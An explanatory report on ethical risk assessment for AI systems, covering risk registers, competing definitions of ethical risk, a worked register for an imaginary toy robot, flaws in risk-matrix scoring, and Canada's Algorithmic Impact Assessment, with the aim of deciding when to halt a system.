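# Ethical risk assessment and the decision to halt an AI system

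## What an ethical risk assessment is and what it can decide

An ethical risk assessment is a structured study of how a technical system could harm or wrong people. Organisations use it to decide whether to build or use the system, and on what terms. The method comes from safety engineering. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes ordinary risk assessment as finding the events that could cause harm, judging how serious and how acceptable that harm would be, and then working out how to reduce it. Ethical risk assessment keeps these three stages but widens the range of harms to include deception and the loss of privacy or work.

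The results of an ethical risk assessment usually go into a *risk register*, a maintained list with a rating, an owner, planned countermeasures and a status for each risk. A related tool is the *impact assessment*, a structured study of how a system may affect people and their rights, which organisations usually carry out before the system is used. "Ethical risk" has several competing definitions. In the loosest sense, it is the possibility that an AI system harms or wrongs people, as distinct from any loss to the organisation that runs it.

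### A triage tool, step by step

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. The hospital's managers want to buy software that ranks waiting patients by urgency, using their reception notes, pulse, blood pressure and past records.

The assessors begin with the *affected people*, meaning everyone the system acts on or decides about, whether or not they use it. Nurses will use the tool, but nearly all of the danger is to patients. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes the user of an AI system, such as a loan officer, from the person the decision is about, such as the loan applicant.

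The assessment then lists the possible harms. A woman having a heart attack with unusual symptoms gets a low score and waits two hours. Patients who speak little English give short answers, and short notes produce low scores. Nurses who stop judging urgency for themselves get worse at it. The list also includes harms that are not injuries, such as not telling patients that software set their place in the queue. A team of engineers and managers would probably miss a few of these, which is one reason the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call for companies to consult the people they may affect, directly and with allowance for language barriers. Here that means finding patients who needed an interpreter last year and asking them how triage went.

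The assessors then rate each harm for *severity* and *likelihood*, and most frameworks merge the two into one rating. Under the UN principles, severity depends roughly on how grave the harm is ("scale"), how many people it reaches ("scope") and whether anyone can put it right afterwards ("irremediable character"). The harm from treating a heart attack late is grave and often permanent. As for likelihood, if tests show that the tool dangerously under-ranks only one patient in a thousand, that would still be 73 people a year out of 73,000.

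A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The hospital decides that a nurse will look at every low-ranked patient within fifteen minutes, and expects this to catch two errors in three, leaving about 24 a year. These are the *residual risk*, the risk that remains if the mitigations work. That assumption is doubtful, because the fifteen-minute check is the first task staff skip when forty people are waiting on a Saturday night, and the actual number of missed errors then rises back towards 73 a year.

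Whether 24 is too many depends on what happens without the tool. A training card for teams that build AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks of leaving a system out as well as those of using it. It also recommends starting with the ethical risks of the activity itself, with or without AI. If the hospital's nurses, working alone, would dangerously under-rank 40 patients a year, the tool looks better by comparison. A named *risk owner*, such as the clinical director, accepts the remaining risk and answers for it.

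The next step is review. The hospital might set a *stop condition* in advance, a finding that obliges it to halt the system, such as more than six dangerous under-rankings in a month. It should also repeat the whole assessment from time to time. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective because it depends on whether the team can imagine what might go wrong, and they want it repeated throughout a product's life. Lu and colleagues observe that in practice it is often done only once.

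### The possible decisions

In this report, *halt* means stopping a system, either by a pause, which has an intended end, or by a withdrawal, which does not. Instead of halting a system, an organisation can attach conditions to it or limit its purposes, users, places or functions.

| Decision | What it would mean for the triage tool | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build or buy | Nurses go on ranking patients themselves | The project's sponsor, or a committee that refuses approval |
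| Continue | The tool goes live as planned | The project team or the risk owner |
| Continue with conditions | The tool goes live once the fifteen-minute check is in place | The risk owner, often on a committee's advice |
| Restrict | The tool ranks adults only | The risk owner or a senior manager |
| Pause | Nurses rank alone until the vendor explains a run of errors | The manager on duty in an emergency, otherwise senior management |
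| Withdraw | The hospital ends the contract | Senior management or the board |

Higher-rated risks tend to go to more senior decision-makers. In the scheme on the Ministry of Defence card, project teams or business units manage minor and moderate risks, major risks need department-level oversight, and ministers or senior officials review critical risks. Some companies, including Sony and Adobe, have set up AI ethics committees. These committees can approve and monitor projects, but Lu and colleagues warn that they may lack the expertise for a particular case.

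If the hospital bought the system from a vendor, it can switch off its own copy, but only the vendor can withdraw the product everywhere. Under the UN principles, what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes an impact on people's rights should cease or prevent it. A company that contributes to the impact should end its contribution and use any leverage it has over the others involved. A company that has only a business link to the harm, and no leverage, should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whom that would hurt. The hospital also has to assess whom switching off the tool would hurt, because patients would go back to a system with 40 dangerous errors a year.

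An assessment done only once, before launch, can stop a purchase or attach conditions to it, but it cannot lead to a pause or withdrawal in response to later events because nobody is collecting the findings that would justify one.

### Why a security or financial register misses people outside

A hospital already keeps registers of financial and computer security risks, which list what the hospital could lose. In a financial register, the woman with the heart attack appears as a possible negligence claim, fine or bad publicity. Insurance, an indemnity clause in the vendor's contract and a good press office can reduce the hospital's loss, but they don't shorten her wait. If she recovers and never learns what happened, she makes no claim, so the register has no entry for her. A security register covers break-ins, leaks and tampering, but not a triage tool that works as its makers intended and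 still puts the wrong patients last.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with one vision model used in two businesses. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients suffer if it is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer uses it to process returned stock, and fraudsters who fool it cost the retailer money. A financial risk register would fully capture the retailer's losses but would include the harm to patients only through its financial effect on the hospital. The United Nations allows companies to assess human rights within their ordinary risk-management systems, provided they go beyond "material risks to the company itself" to include risks to the people whose rights are at stake.

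Internal registers are private, so the nearest evidence comes from what companies publish. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies submit to the securities regulator. The share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a close reading of 50 companies, the average filing had eleven sentences on legal risks from AI, eight on competition, five on risks to society and two on reputation. The count for society is generous, because one example under that heading is a warning by the energy technology company Baker Hughes that attackers will use AI, which is a risk to Baker Hughes itself. None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental harm or people losing their livelihoods to AI.

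This is partly because the law only requires companies to disclose risks that are material to the business or its investors. Saeri and colleagues searched more broadly, reviewing 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including AI ethics statements, and counting any public acknowledgement of an AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge none, though some of these may still manage AI risks privately. Discrimination, which harms people outside the company, was among the five risks that companies acknowledged most, so companies that write about AI risk do sometimes look beyond their own losses.

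### Three definitions of ethical risk

The oldest of the three comes from *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the first edition of the British Standards Institution's (BSI) guidance BS 8611. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm occurring", given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2023. Its successor, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), revises the material that helps users identify ethical risks and also treats physical hazards as ethical ones, alongside psychological and social hazards. A hospital can easily use this approach because it can estimate and compare probabilities of harm.

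The second definition starts from values. The IEEE (2021), an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000 as a process for handling ethical concerns during system design, and it became an international standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) quote its definition of ethical risk as a "risk to ethical values". Here, risk means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an ethical value is one that supports judgements of right and wrong within a culture. Project teams identify these values by consulting selected stakeholders, then rank the values. By this definition, the triage tool could pose an ethical risk by threatening fairness or dignity, even if it injured no patients. The weak point is the choice of stakeholders, because if nobody who needs an interpreter took part, the list may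 lack the value that matters most to them.

In the third definition, which Douglas and colleagues propose themselves, an ethical risk is the possibility that people connected with an AI system fail in their responsibilities to one another.

The three definitions can lead to different assessments of the same case. Suppose the software ranks a patient correctly and she gets prompt treatment, but nobody tells her that software was involved. Under BS 8611, there is little to record unless the secrecy distresses her or erodes public trust. Under IEEE 7000, the assessment depends on whether openness is on the list of values, and under the Douglas definition, it depends on whether the hospital owed her the information.

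### Harm and wrong

An action can wrong people without harming them. Most people would agree that a drunk driver who speeds down a street and hits nobody has wronged everyone on that street, even though no one is worse off. A harm sets back someone's interests, whereas a wrong is a failure to treat people as others ought to treat them, for example by ignoring their rights. Harm can also occur without a wrong, as when a storm takes off a roof.

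Douglas and colleagues use reckless driving to argue that a definition built on harm, like BSI's, leaves something out. The example supports them less than it seems to, because an assessor writes a register entry before the event. The probability of harm was high at that point, so an assessor using BS 8611 would have given the drive a high risk rating. The definition does fail after a lucky escape, when a reviewer who looks for harm finds none and closes the entry. It also fails when the chance of harm was tiny from the start, as with the patient ranked without her knowledge, because the entry never rises above "low". Some philosophers try to fix these failures by counting exposure to risk as a harm in itself. But nearly everything people do puts somebody at slight risk, so people would be harming each other almost constantly.

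Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, consider four earlier explanations of what is wrong with the drive. The first is based on people's interest in controlling the risks they run, and the second on what they may reasonably expect of other drivers. According to the third, the driver presumes an authority over their lives that he does not have, and according to the fourth, he takes safe options away from them. Maheshwari and Nyholm think none of these fully explains what is wrong with one party having such power over another. To explain it, they borrow the idea of *domination* from republican political theory, in which a person is unfree while living at someone else's discretion. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. He is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

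### The account of Douglas, Lacey and Howard

An ethical risk for an AI system is the possibility that one stakeholder fails to meet an ethical responsibility to another. A stakeholder is anyone who may affect the system or be affected by its use. A person is *at* ethical risk if she depends on someone who makes decisions about the AI and who could wrong or harm her by failing in a duty. A vendor that skips its safety tests therefore runs an ethical risk itself and puts patients at ethical risk.

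Douglas and colleagues assume that only humans are moral agents, so software can cause a bad outcome but has no duties. Before an outcome occurs, a decision-maker has obligations to assess the risk, reduce it, manage it and tell others about it. Afterwards, the decision-maker must explain what happened, and may also deserve blame or owe compensation. For example, if a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, its developer owes everyone concerned an explanation, but deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and failed to take effective precautions.

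Douglas and colleagues identify the *decision-maker*, the *beneficiary* and the *exposed person* for each risk to work out who owes what to whom. A climber alone on a rock face holds all three roles. When different parties are involved, the roles form one of four patterns, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. In the table, A is always the decision-maker.

| Pattern | Who benefits | Who bears the risk | Example |
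|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | B | B | A robotaxi developer decides, and the passenger gets both the ride and the danger |
| Guarantor | B | A | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if work they make with its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | A | B | The developer of an AI that designs surgical tools gains, and the worker who 3D-prints a flawed design bears the risk |
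| Adjudicatory | B | C | A regulator decides who may gain from a system and who must live with its risks |

Somebody depends on A in every row. The negative externality is the worrying case, because a decision-maker who benefits but bears none of the risk has a strong incentive to take too much of it.

People can depend on a decision-maker without having grounds for complaint, as patients depend on surgeons. Dependence becomes domination when the decision-maker also has more power than the exposed person and can use it arbitrarily, which means that no effective and commonly known rules or procedures constrain it from outside. Robotaxi passengers depend on the developer, but they chose to get in and the developer answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. They can campaign for a ban, and traffic law sets some limits, but otherwise the developer decides how its cars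 behave on their streets, and so it dominates them. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One mother, whose son had nearly been hit, complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

### Does the account help anyone decide to stop?

The account sets no threshold for halting a system. Douglas and colleagues conclude that robotaxi developers dominate other road users, and then list the developers' obligations, but they do not say that the cars must come off the road. Nearly every AI system has an owner who makes decisions and a public that depends on them, so a rule to halt every system that poses an ethical risk would halt almost all of them. The account also does not rank possible failures of duty by urgency, so an organisation still needs to consider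 severity and likelihood to do that.

An ethical risk assessment does help find people whose harm is hidden by a total. In the hospital example, there were 24 dangerous errors a year with the tool, against 40 with nurses alone. Suppose that 18 of the 24 involved patients who needed an interpreter, compared with 6 of the 40. The total has fallen, but that group's errors have tripled. Managers who look only at the total would keep using the tool unchanged. An assessor who works through the three roles would look for people who bear the risk without the benefit and find this group. The assessor could then restrict the tool so that anyone who needs an interpreter goes straight to a nurse. If the nurses do as well with these patients as before, the total drops to 12. Comparing total harm therefore also supports the restriction, but only after someone has split the total by group.

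Duties can also supply stop conditions that apply before anyone is harmed. For example, a hospital may owe families an explanation when triage goes wrong. If the vendor of its triage tool cannot explain the tool's rankings, the hospital cannot meet that duty while using the tool and has a reason to pause its use.

Douglas and colleagues are less convincing on what prevents domination. They reasonably point to laws, but they also credit the decision-maker's own ethical responsibilities. Relying on those is like relying on a kind master, because a conscientious developer whom nobody can overrule may stop being conscientious. By the republican standard, the constraint has to come from outside the decision-maker, and people have to know about it. The triage tool meets this fairly hard test only if a patient, a nurse or a regulator could get it switched off under a rule that the hospital wrote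 down beforehand. If only the clinical director can switch it off, and that director also chose the tool and takes credit for the savings, then patients are relying on goodwill, however low the tool's rating in the register.

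## A worked ethical risk register: the RoboTED toy robot

Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* applies the British guidance BS 8611 to an imaginary teddy bear. They took the idea from a character in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), but kept their bear close to existing technology. RoboTed connects to the internet, recognises its owner's face through cameras in its eyes, and crawls. A chatbot on remote servers handles conversation. The bear responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also works as a child minder, letting parents elsewhere watch, listen and speak through it.

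The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each hazard, it advises how to reduce the risk and how to check that the measure works. Winfield and Winkle start from this list, regroup the hazards as physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental, and add several that the standard lacks, such as weak security and missing data logs. Their register has 13 rows, seven of which appear here, slightly shortened.

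| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Design the chatbot to avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trusting by the child | She cannot tell which mode the bear is in | High | Notify her when child-minder mode is on, and use her parents' own voices in it |
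| Over-trusting by the parents | They come to rely on the child-minder function | High | Remove the function |
| Weak security | Hackers reach the bear's sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
| Lack of transparency | Without data logs, nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build a secure data logger into the bear |
| Battery overheating | Batteries or chargers overheat or catch fire | Medium | Avoid lithium-ion batteries |

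The addiction row also covers attachment. A child who depends on the bear may be distressed if it breaks or changes, for example if it stops recognizing her face. To prevent deception, Winfield and Winkle would stop the chatbot from using phrases like "I like you". A child who trusts the bear too much can be hurt if she tells it a secret while her parents are listening, or if she tells it something she is too embarrassed to tell them directly, hoping they will hear, and nobody is listening.

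### What the exercise changed in the design

The biggest change was the removal of the child minder, one of the bear's five functions. Winfield and Winkle recommended this because they thought the danger of parents relying on the child minder was too great. Removing it also prevents the child from being confused about modes, because the bear has only one mode if parents cannot speak through it. Other rows led to additions, including the sleep function, the data logger and a crawling noise to stop adults tripping over the bear.

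The data logger conflicts with the register's privacy row, which calls for deleting children's pictures and voice recordings immediately after use. Winfield and Winkle limit the conflict by storing the log only inside the bear and keeping only the last few hours. Even so, anyone who picked up the bear and got past its security could recover a few hours of its replies to a child.

Removing the child-minder function was easy because RoboTED has no manufacturer, no sales forecast and no parents who have already paid for that function. The exercise is good evidence that an assessment can find reasons to drop a feature, but no evidence that a company would act on them.

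Winfield and Winkle describe the "Level" column as the likelihood of each risk, and their table has no column for severity. Tripping over the bear and a battery fire are therefore both rated Medium. Yet they remove the child minder because the risk "and its consequences" are so great, which is partly a judgement of severity. A reader with only the table could not tell why this High risk led to a deletion while the other three led to extra safeguards.

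The register also has no risk owner, status or stop condition. That is reasonable for a product that exists only as a design, but a company selling the bear would need all three to decide when to stop selling it.

### Registers for real projects

Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built *QB4AIRA*, a bank of questions for finding AI risks, and tried it on real projects. They collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, merged them into 293, and sorted them into three tiers for executives, managers and technical staff. Their register template includes an identifier, a category, a title, a description, the causes of the risk and the interview questions. A column for causes would be a useful addition to RoboTED's register, because a team that knows only the harm may treat a symptom and leave the cause in place.

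In January and February 2023, Lee and colleagues assessed eight early-stage AI projects at a national research organisation, including one on drug discovery. Each assessment was an interview of about an hour and a half with one to four people. Some projects had high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency, while most had low risks in *contestability*, meaning people's ability to challenge what a system does to them. The low contestability risks may partly reflect the question bank, which has 71 questions on human well-being and only four on contestability, or may arise because early research projects make few decisions about people. Participants found the questions useful but said that some did not fit the stage their projects had reached. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the bank lacks concrete measures for scoring risks.

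The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September 2026, does include scores. It comes with a workbook in which public bodies record each risk, its assessment and the planned treatment. A department may keep its existing register instead if that register tracks risks, mitigations and owners. The toolkit's nine risk categories include fairness, contestability and redress, and people and the environment, alongside finance and security. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For members of the public, part of the scale looks like this:

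| Score | Likelihood | Delay in reaching a service | Extra cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | 1–4 hours | £1,000–£5,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | 4–8 hours | £5,000–£20,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | 8–24 hours | £20,000–£100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 |

The impact scale for citizens also covers complaints, public trust, satisfaction and fairness, but it does not mention injury or death at any level. The toolkit includes a question about whether a system could affect anyone's physical or mental well-being. A team that answers yes then has to choose an impact score without a comparable example, on a scale where a 25-hour delay counts as "catastrophic".

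The guidance on contestability is inconsistent. The list of categories includes the risk that people might be unable to challenge a decision or get redress. But in the table of *risk appetite* (how much risk a department will accept), the most cautious departments have "zero appetite" for projects where affected people might contest a decision. A department could satisfy that wording by making complaints impossible, which would increase the original risk.

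A team that wants a longer list of harms could use the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database launched in 2024 that collects risks from dozens of published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains. Many of its entries are harms to people outside the organisation, such as discrimination, exposure to toxic content, loss of privacy, fraud, over-reliance on AI, loss of autonomy and worse jobs. It also lists unequal performance across groups, which has no row in the RoboTed register. For example, the bear might understand most children well but fail completely with a child who stammers.

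### A fuller row

The following illustrative row combines the addiction hazard from the RoboTED register with the fields a company would need to decide when to stop selling the bear or switch off a function. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk | Addiction: the child plays obsessively, withdraws from family and friends, and is distressed when the bear changes or breaks |
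| Who is harmed | Children aged three to eight, especially those with few other playmates |
| Who benefits | The child, who enjoys the bear; her parents, who get free time; the company, which sells more stories the longer she plays |
| Severity | Moderate for most affected children, serious for a few |
| Mitigation | The bear falls asleep after 45 minutes of play |
| Residual likelihood | 2 children in a home trial of 100, with the sleep function on |
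| Reversibility | Usually reversible within weeks; unknown for the youngest children |
| Risk owner | The head of child safety, whose pay does not depend on sales |
| Means of complaint | A phone line for parents and teachers; the company also calls 50 randomly chosen families each month |
| Stop condition | Four or more of the 50 families report obsessive play in one month |
| What happens then | The company winds down the chatbot over two weeks; songs and recorded stories continue |
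| Evidence needed to resume | A new home trial, run by psychologists outside the company, that meets a limit set before it starts |

The company calls families itself because a complaint line alone would miss most of this harm. A four-year-old will not phone it, and her parents may welcome the quiet rather than complain.

The number that triggers the stop condition also needs checking. If 2% of children play obsessively, chance alone would produce the threshold of four or more cases among 50 families about once in five years. If the share rose to 10%, the company would reach the threshold in about three months out of four. With a threshold of two families, the company would catch problems sooner, but at the 2% rate it would stop the chatbot unnecessarily in roughly one month out of four.

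Stopping can itself cause the harm in this row. A bear that goes silent overnight would distress the children most attached to it, so the row includes a gradual wind-down. For a battery fire, the company would want an immediate recall, so it makes sense to write a separate stop procedure for each risk.

### The arithmetic of risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid that gives a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. Suppose a company scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get the rating. If RoboTED mishears song requests nearly every day, which is only annoying, that risk scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, so its rating is 5. A battery fire that kills a child scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so its rating is also 5. If the company works through its register from the highest rating down, the two risks get equal priority.

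Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. On an *ordinal* scale, 4 is worse than 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but people readily multiply the numbers assigned to them.

The choice of numbers can change the order of the risks. On a scale of 1 to 5, a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks below an unlikely, moderate harm, which scores 2 × 3 = 6. An organisation could just as well number the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is one of several numberings that Krisper lists. The catastrophe would then score 1 × 16 = 16 and rank above the moderate harm, which would score 2 × 4 = 8.

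Wide categories cause a separate problem. In the UK toolkit, a 4% chance of a death and a one-in-a-million chance of a death both get a 1 for likelihood, so they get the same score even though the first is 40,000 times as probable. Cox calls this *range compression* in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

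Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, and the small spills would get a medium rating because each one is negligible. The ten-pound spill would get a high rating, although it releases less than a fifth as much fuel. A register can underrate harm to people in the same way, when thousands of small upsets each look too minor to matter.

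Cox's most serious result concerns hazards where severity and frequency are negatively correlated, so that the worse ones happen less often. In his simple two-by-two matrix, a hazard is low risk if both are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 gets a medium rating, and its true risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both gets a low rating, but its true risk is about 0.14, more than twice as much. In this setup every medium hazard has a smaller true risk than every low one, so an organisation would do better by choosing at random than by following the matrix.

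Negative correlation is common because organisations have usually already worked to make their worst hazards rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to build a matrix for twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), and risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix ranked the real infections correctly across categories. To produce the reversal that Cox predicted, they had to add invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They conclude that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it. Twelve infections are too few to show how often reversals happen in other fields.

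Their data also show that better numbers do not remove the ethical question. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein–Barr virus, which is usually mild, a severity of 100. HIV turned up in about one donor in a million and Epstein–Barr in nine out of ten. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein–Barr, so given those severities, the expected harm from Epstein–Barr is 900 times as large. But multiplying assumes that many small harms can outweigh a few terrible ones, and whether a hospital should care 900 times as much about Epstein–Barr depends on whether that assumption is right.

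### Harm concentrated in one group

A risk score can hide harm to one group, as the hospital's total did for patients who needed an interpreter. Suppose 10,000 children own the bear and it seriously upsets 200 of them because it keeps failing to understand what they say. That is 2%, a likelihood of 1 on the toolkit's scale. With a severity of 4, the risk scores 4 out of 25.

Now suppose 500 of the children stammer, and 150 of the 200 upset children are among them. The rate of upset is 30% for children who stammer and about 0.5% for everyone else. For the first group, the likelihood is 3 and the score is 12. Giving these children their own row would record that score in the register.

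The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* asks teams whether a model gives worse results for a particular group and what they would do about it. It also asks about combinations of characteristics, which matter because a bear might work for most girls and most children who stammer but fail girls who stammer. But its scoring method does not require a separate score for each group, so a team can find a disparity and still enter a single average score.

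Totals can also hide harm that is spread over several rows. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international risk standard as saying that users of a matrix cannot add risks up, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. A lonely child who stammers might be at low risk of addiction, deception and humiliation in three separate rows, and nobody would rate her situation as a whole.

### Why raters disagree

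Some disagreement comes from unclear scales. The hospital triage tool described earlier dangerously under-ranks one patient in a thousand. One assessor could read "likelihood" as the chance of the error for each patient, which is 0.1% and scores 1. Another could read it as the chance that the error happens at least once this year, which is almost 100% with 73,000 patients and scores 5. If both give it a severity of 5, the first enters a risk score of 5 in the register and the second enters 25. Neither has made a mistake, because the scale does not specify a period or a population.

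People also have habits that distort ratings. Krisper notes that they avoid the ends of a scale, and that the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, add optimism and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number anyone mentions. They also note that a team that rates its own project as high-risk may have to delay the launch or pay for more safeguards, which gives it a reason to find the risk manageable.

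Other disagreements are about harm itself. For *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for disability-related harms in language models, four people rated how harmful various prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Such ratings can help an organisation decide which risk to tackle first, but under a rule such as "stop at 4", whether the system stops would depend on who did the rating.

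When the raters had to label the models' answers as either harmful or safe, they agreed much less. Their average score was 0.31 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for pity and erasure, although erasure was among the categories rated most harmful. Physical injury is easier to recognise than a slight, so a register that includes only the risks everyone agrees on will miss many of the ethical ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raises the similar concern that severity levels may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic changes.

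More expertise does not necessarily reduce disagreement about risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts who rated AI answers on mental health disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be. The difference was modest, with ratings of answers about suicide differing from the average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 members of the public rated the same 150 prompts and disagreed more at intermediate-to-high levels of harm, which is roughly where an organisation would be deciding whether to stop.

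Murphy and Matthews propose rating risks using 64 observable factors instead of overall impressions. To rate how likely a biased result is, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested for bias and how varied the affected population is. As a rule of thumb, the rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each relevant factor. This leaves a record that other people can check, though nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

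The suggested formula is flawed because it can score a severe risk as zero. It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by (1 − control effectiveness/5), where effectiveness runs from 1 to 5. If a team rates its own safeguards 5, the last term is zero, and so is the total, even for a death that is almost certain without those safeguards. A team under deadline pressure could get this result by being too optimistic about that one rating.

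### Severity vetoes, ranges and rules fixed in advance

An organisation can use a *severity veto* to stop a low likelihood from offsetting a severe harm in the risk score. Above a certain severity, it ignores the score and applies a stricter rule. European law has something similar. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act treats some impacts on fundamental rights as unacceptable however unlikely they are, even though it defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

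Sending every potentially fatal risk to senior management, whatever its score, would be more workable than vetoing anything that could kill a child. Taken literally, the veto would ban nearly every toy, since children can choke on a button. Under the referral rule, someone with the power to cancel the bear would have to review the battery fire risk, even though it has the same score as the risk of misheard songs.

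That person would need better information than a likelihood score of 1. Krisper would replace the categories with ranges of real quantities. Suppose engineers believe each bear's yearly chance of a fire is between one in ten million and one in 100,000. With 200,000 bears in use, that means between one fire in 50 years and two fires a year. Both ends count as rare on the five-point scale, but a manager who sees the range would probably pay for more battery tests before the launch.

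Ranges are harder to use for psychological harm. Winfield and Winkle say that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trusting, and Vatanpour and colleagues know of no good alternative to the matrix when data on frequency and severity are missing. A company can still count what it can observe, such as how many children in a trial say that the bear loves them. That count is better evidence than a group of engineers choosing between "Medium" and "High", though it does not measure the harm of deception. Krisper concedes that no scoring method helps with a harm that nobody thought to list.

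Organisations can also declare their decision rule before they see the results. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for changes to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. The rule includes a maximum level of harm and a minimum level of success. If existing records cannot settle whether a change meets these limits, the organisation works out the best and worst cases and identifies what further evidence it needs.

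In the home trial of RoboTED, two of the 100 children played obsessively. If the company had required beforehand only that the rate be below 5%, someone would point to the 2% and approve the launch. But the trial was small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. If the rule were that the top of this range must be below 5%, RoboTED would fail and the company would have to run a larger trial. If 8 of 400 children in that trial played obsessively, the top of the range would fall to about 4% and RoboTED would pass.

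Without a rule, managers who had already booked the factory could choose whichever interpretation of the trial results let them go ahead. They could do the same if they could rewrite the rule after the trial, so only someone who gains nothing from the launch can be allowed to change it.

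## Canada's scoring questionnaire for automated decisions

Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to score new automated decision systems before using them. It covers software that makes or supports an *administrative decision*, an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or a disability benefit. The department fills in a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, publishes the results, and adopts the safeguards required for the system's score.

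The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues the directive, and its staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintain the questionnaire. In an outside review, the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the staff call the assessment a work in progress. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions in late 2024 to 106 in the May 2026 version, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

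### From answers to a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system does and who built it |
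| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as immigration or social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, dignity, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, bias, accuracy, security classification |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The points from these questions add up to the *raw impact score*. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, privacy and *procedural fairness*, which includes audit trails and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level: up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), 26–50% is level II (moderate), 51–75% is level III (high) and 76% or more is level IV (very high).

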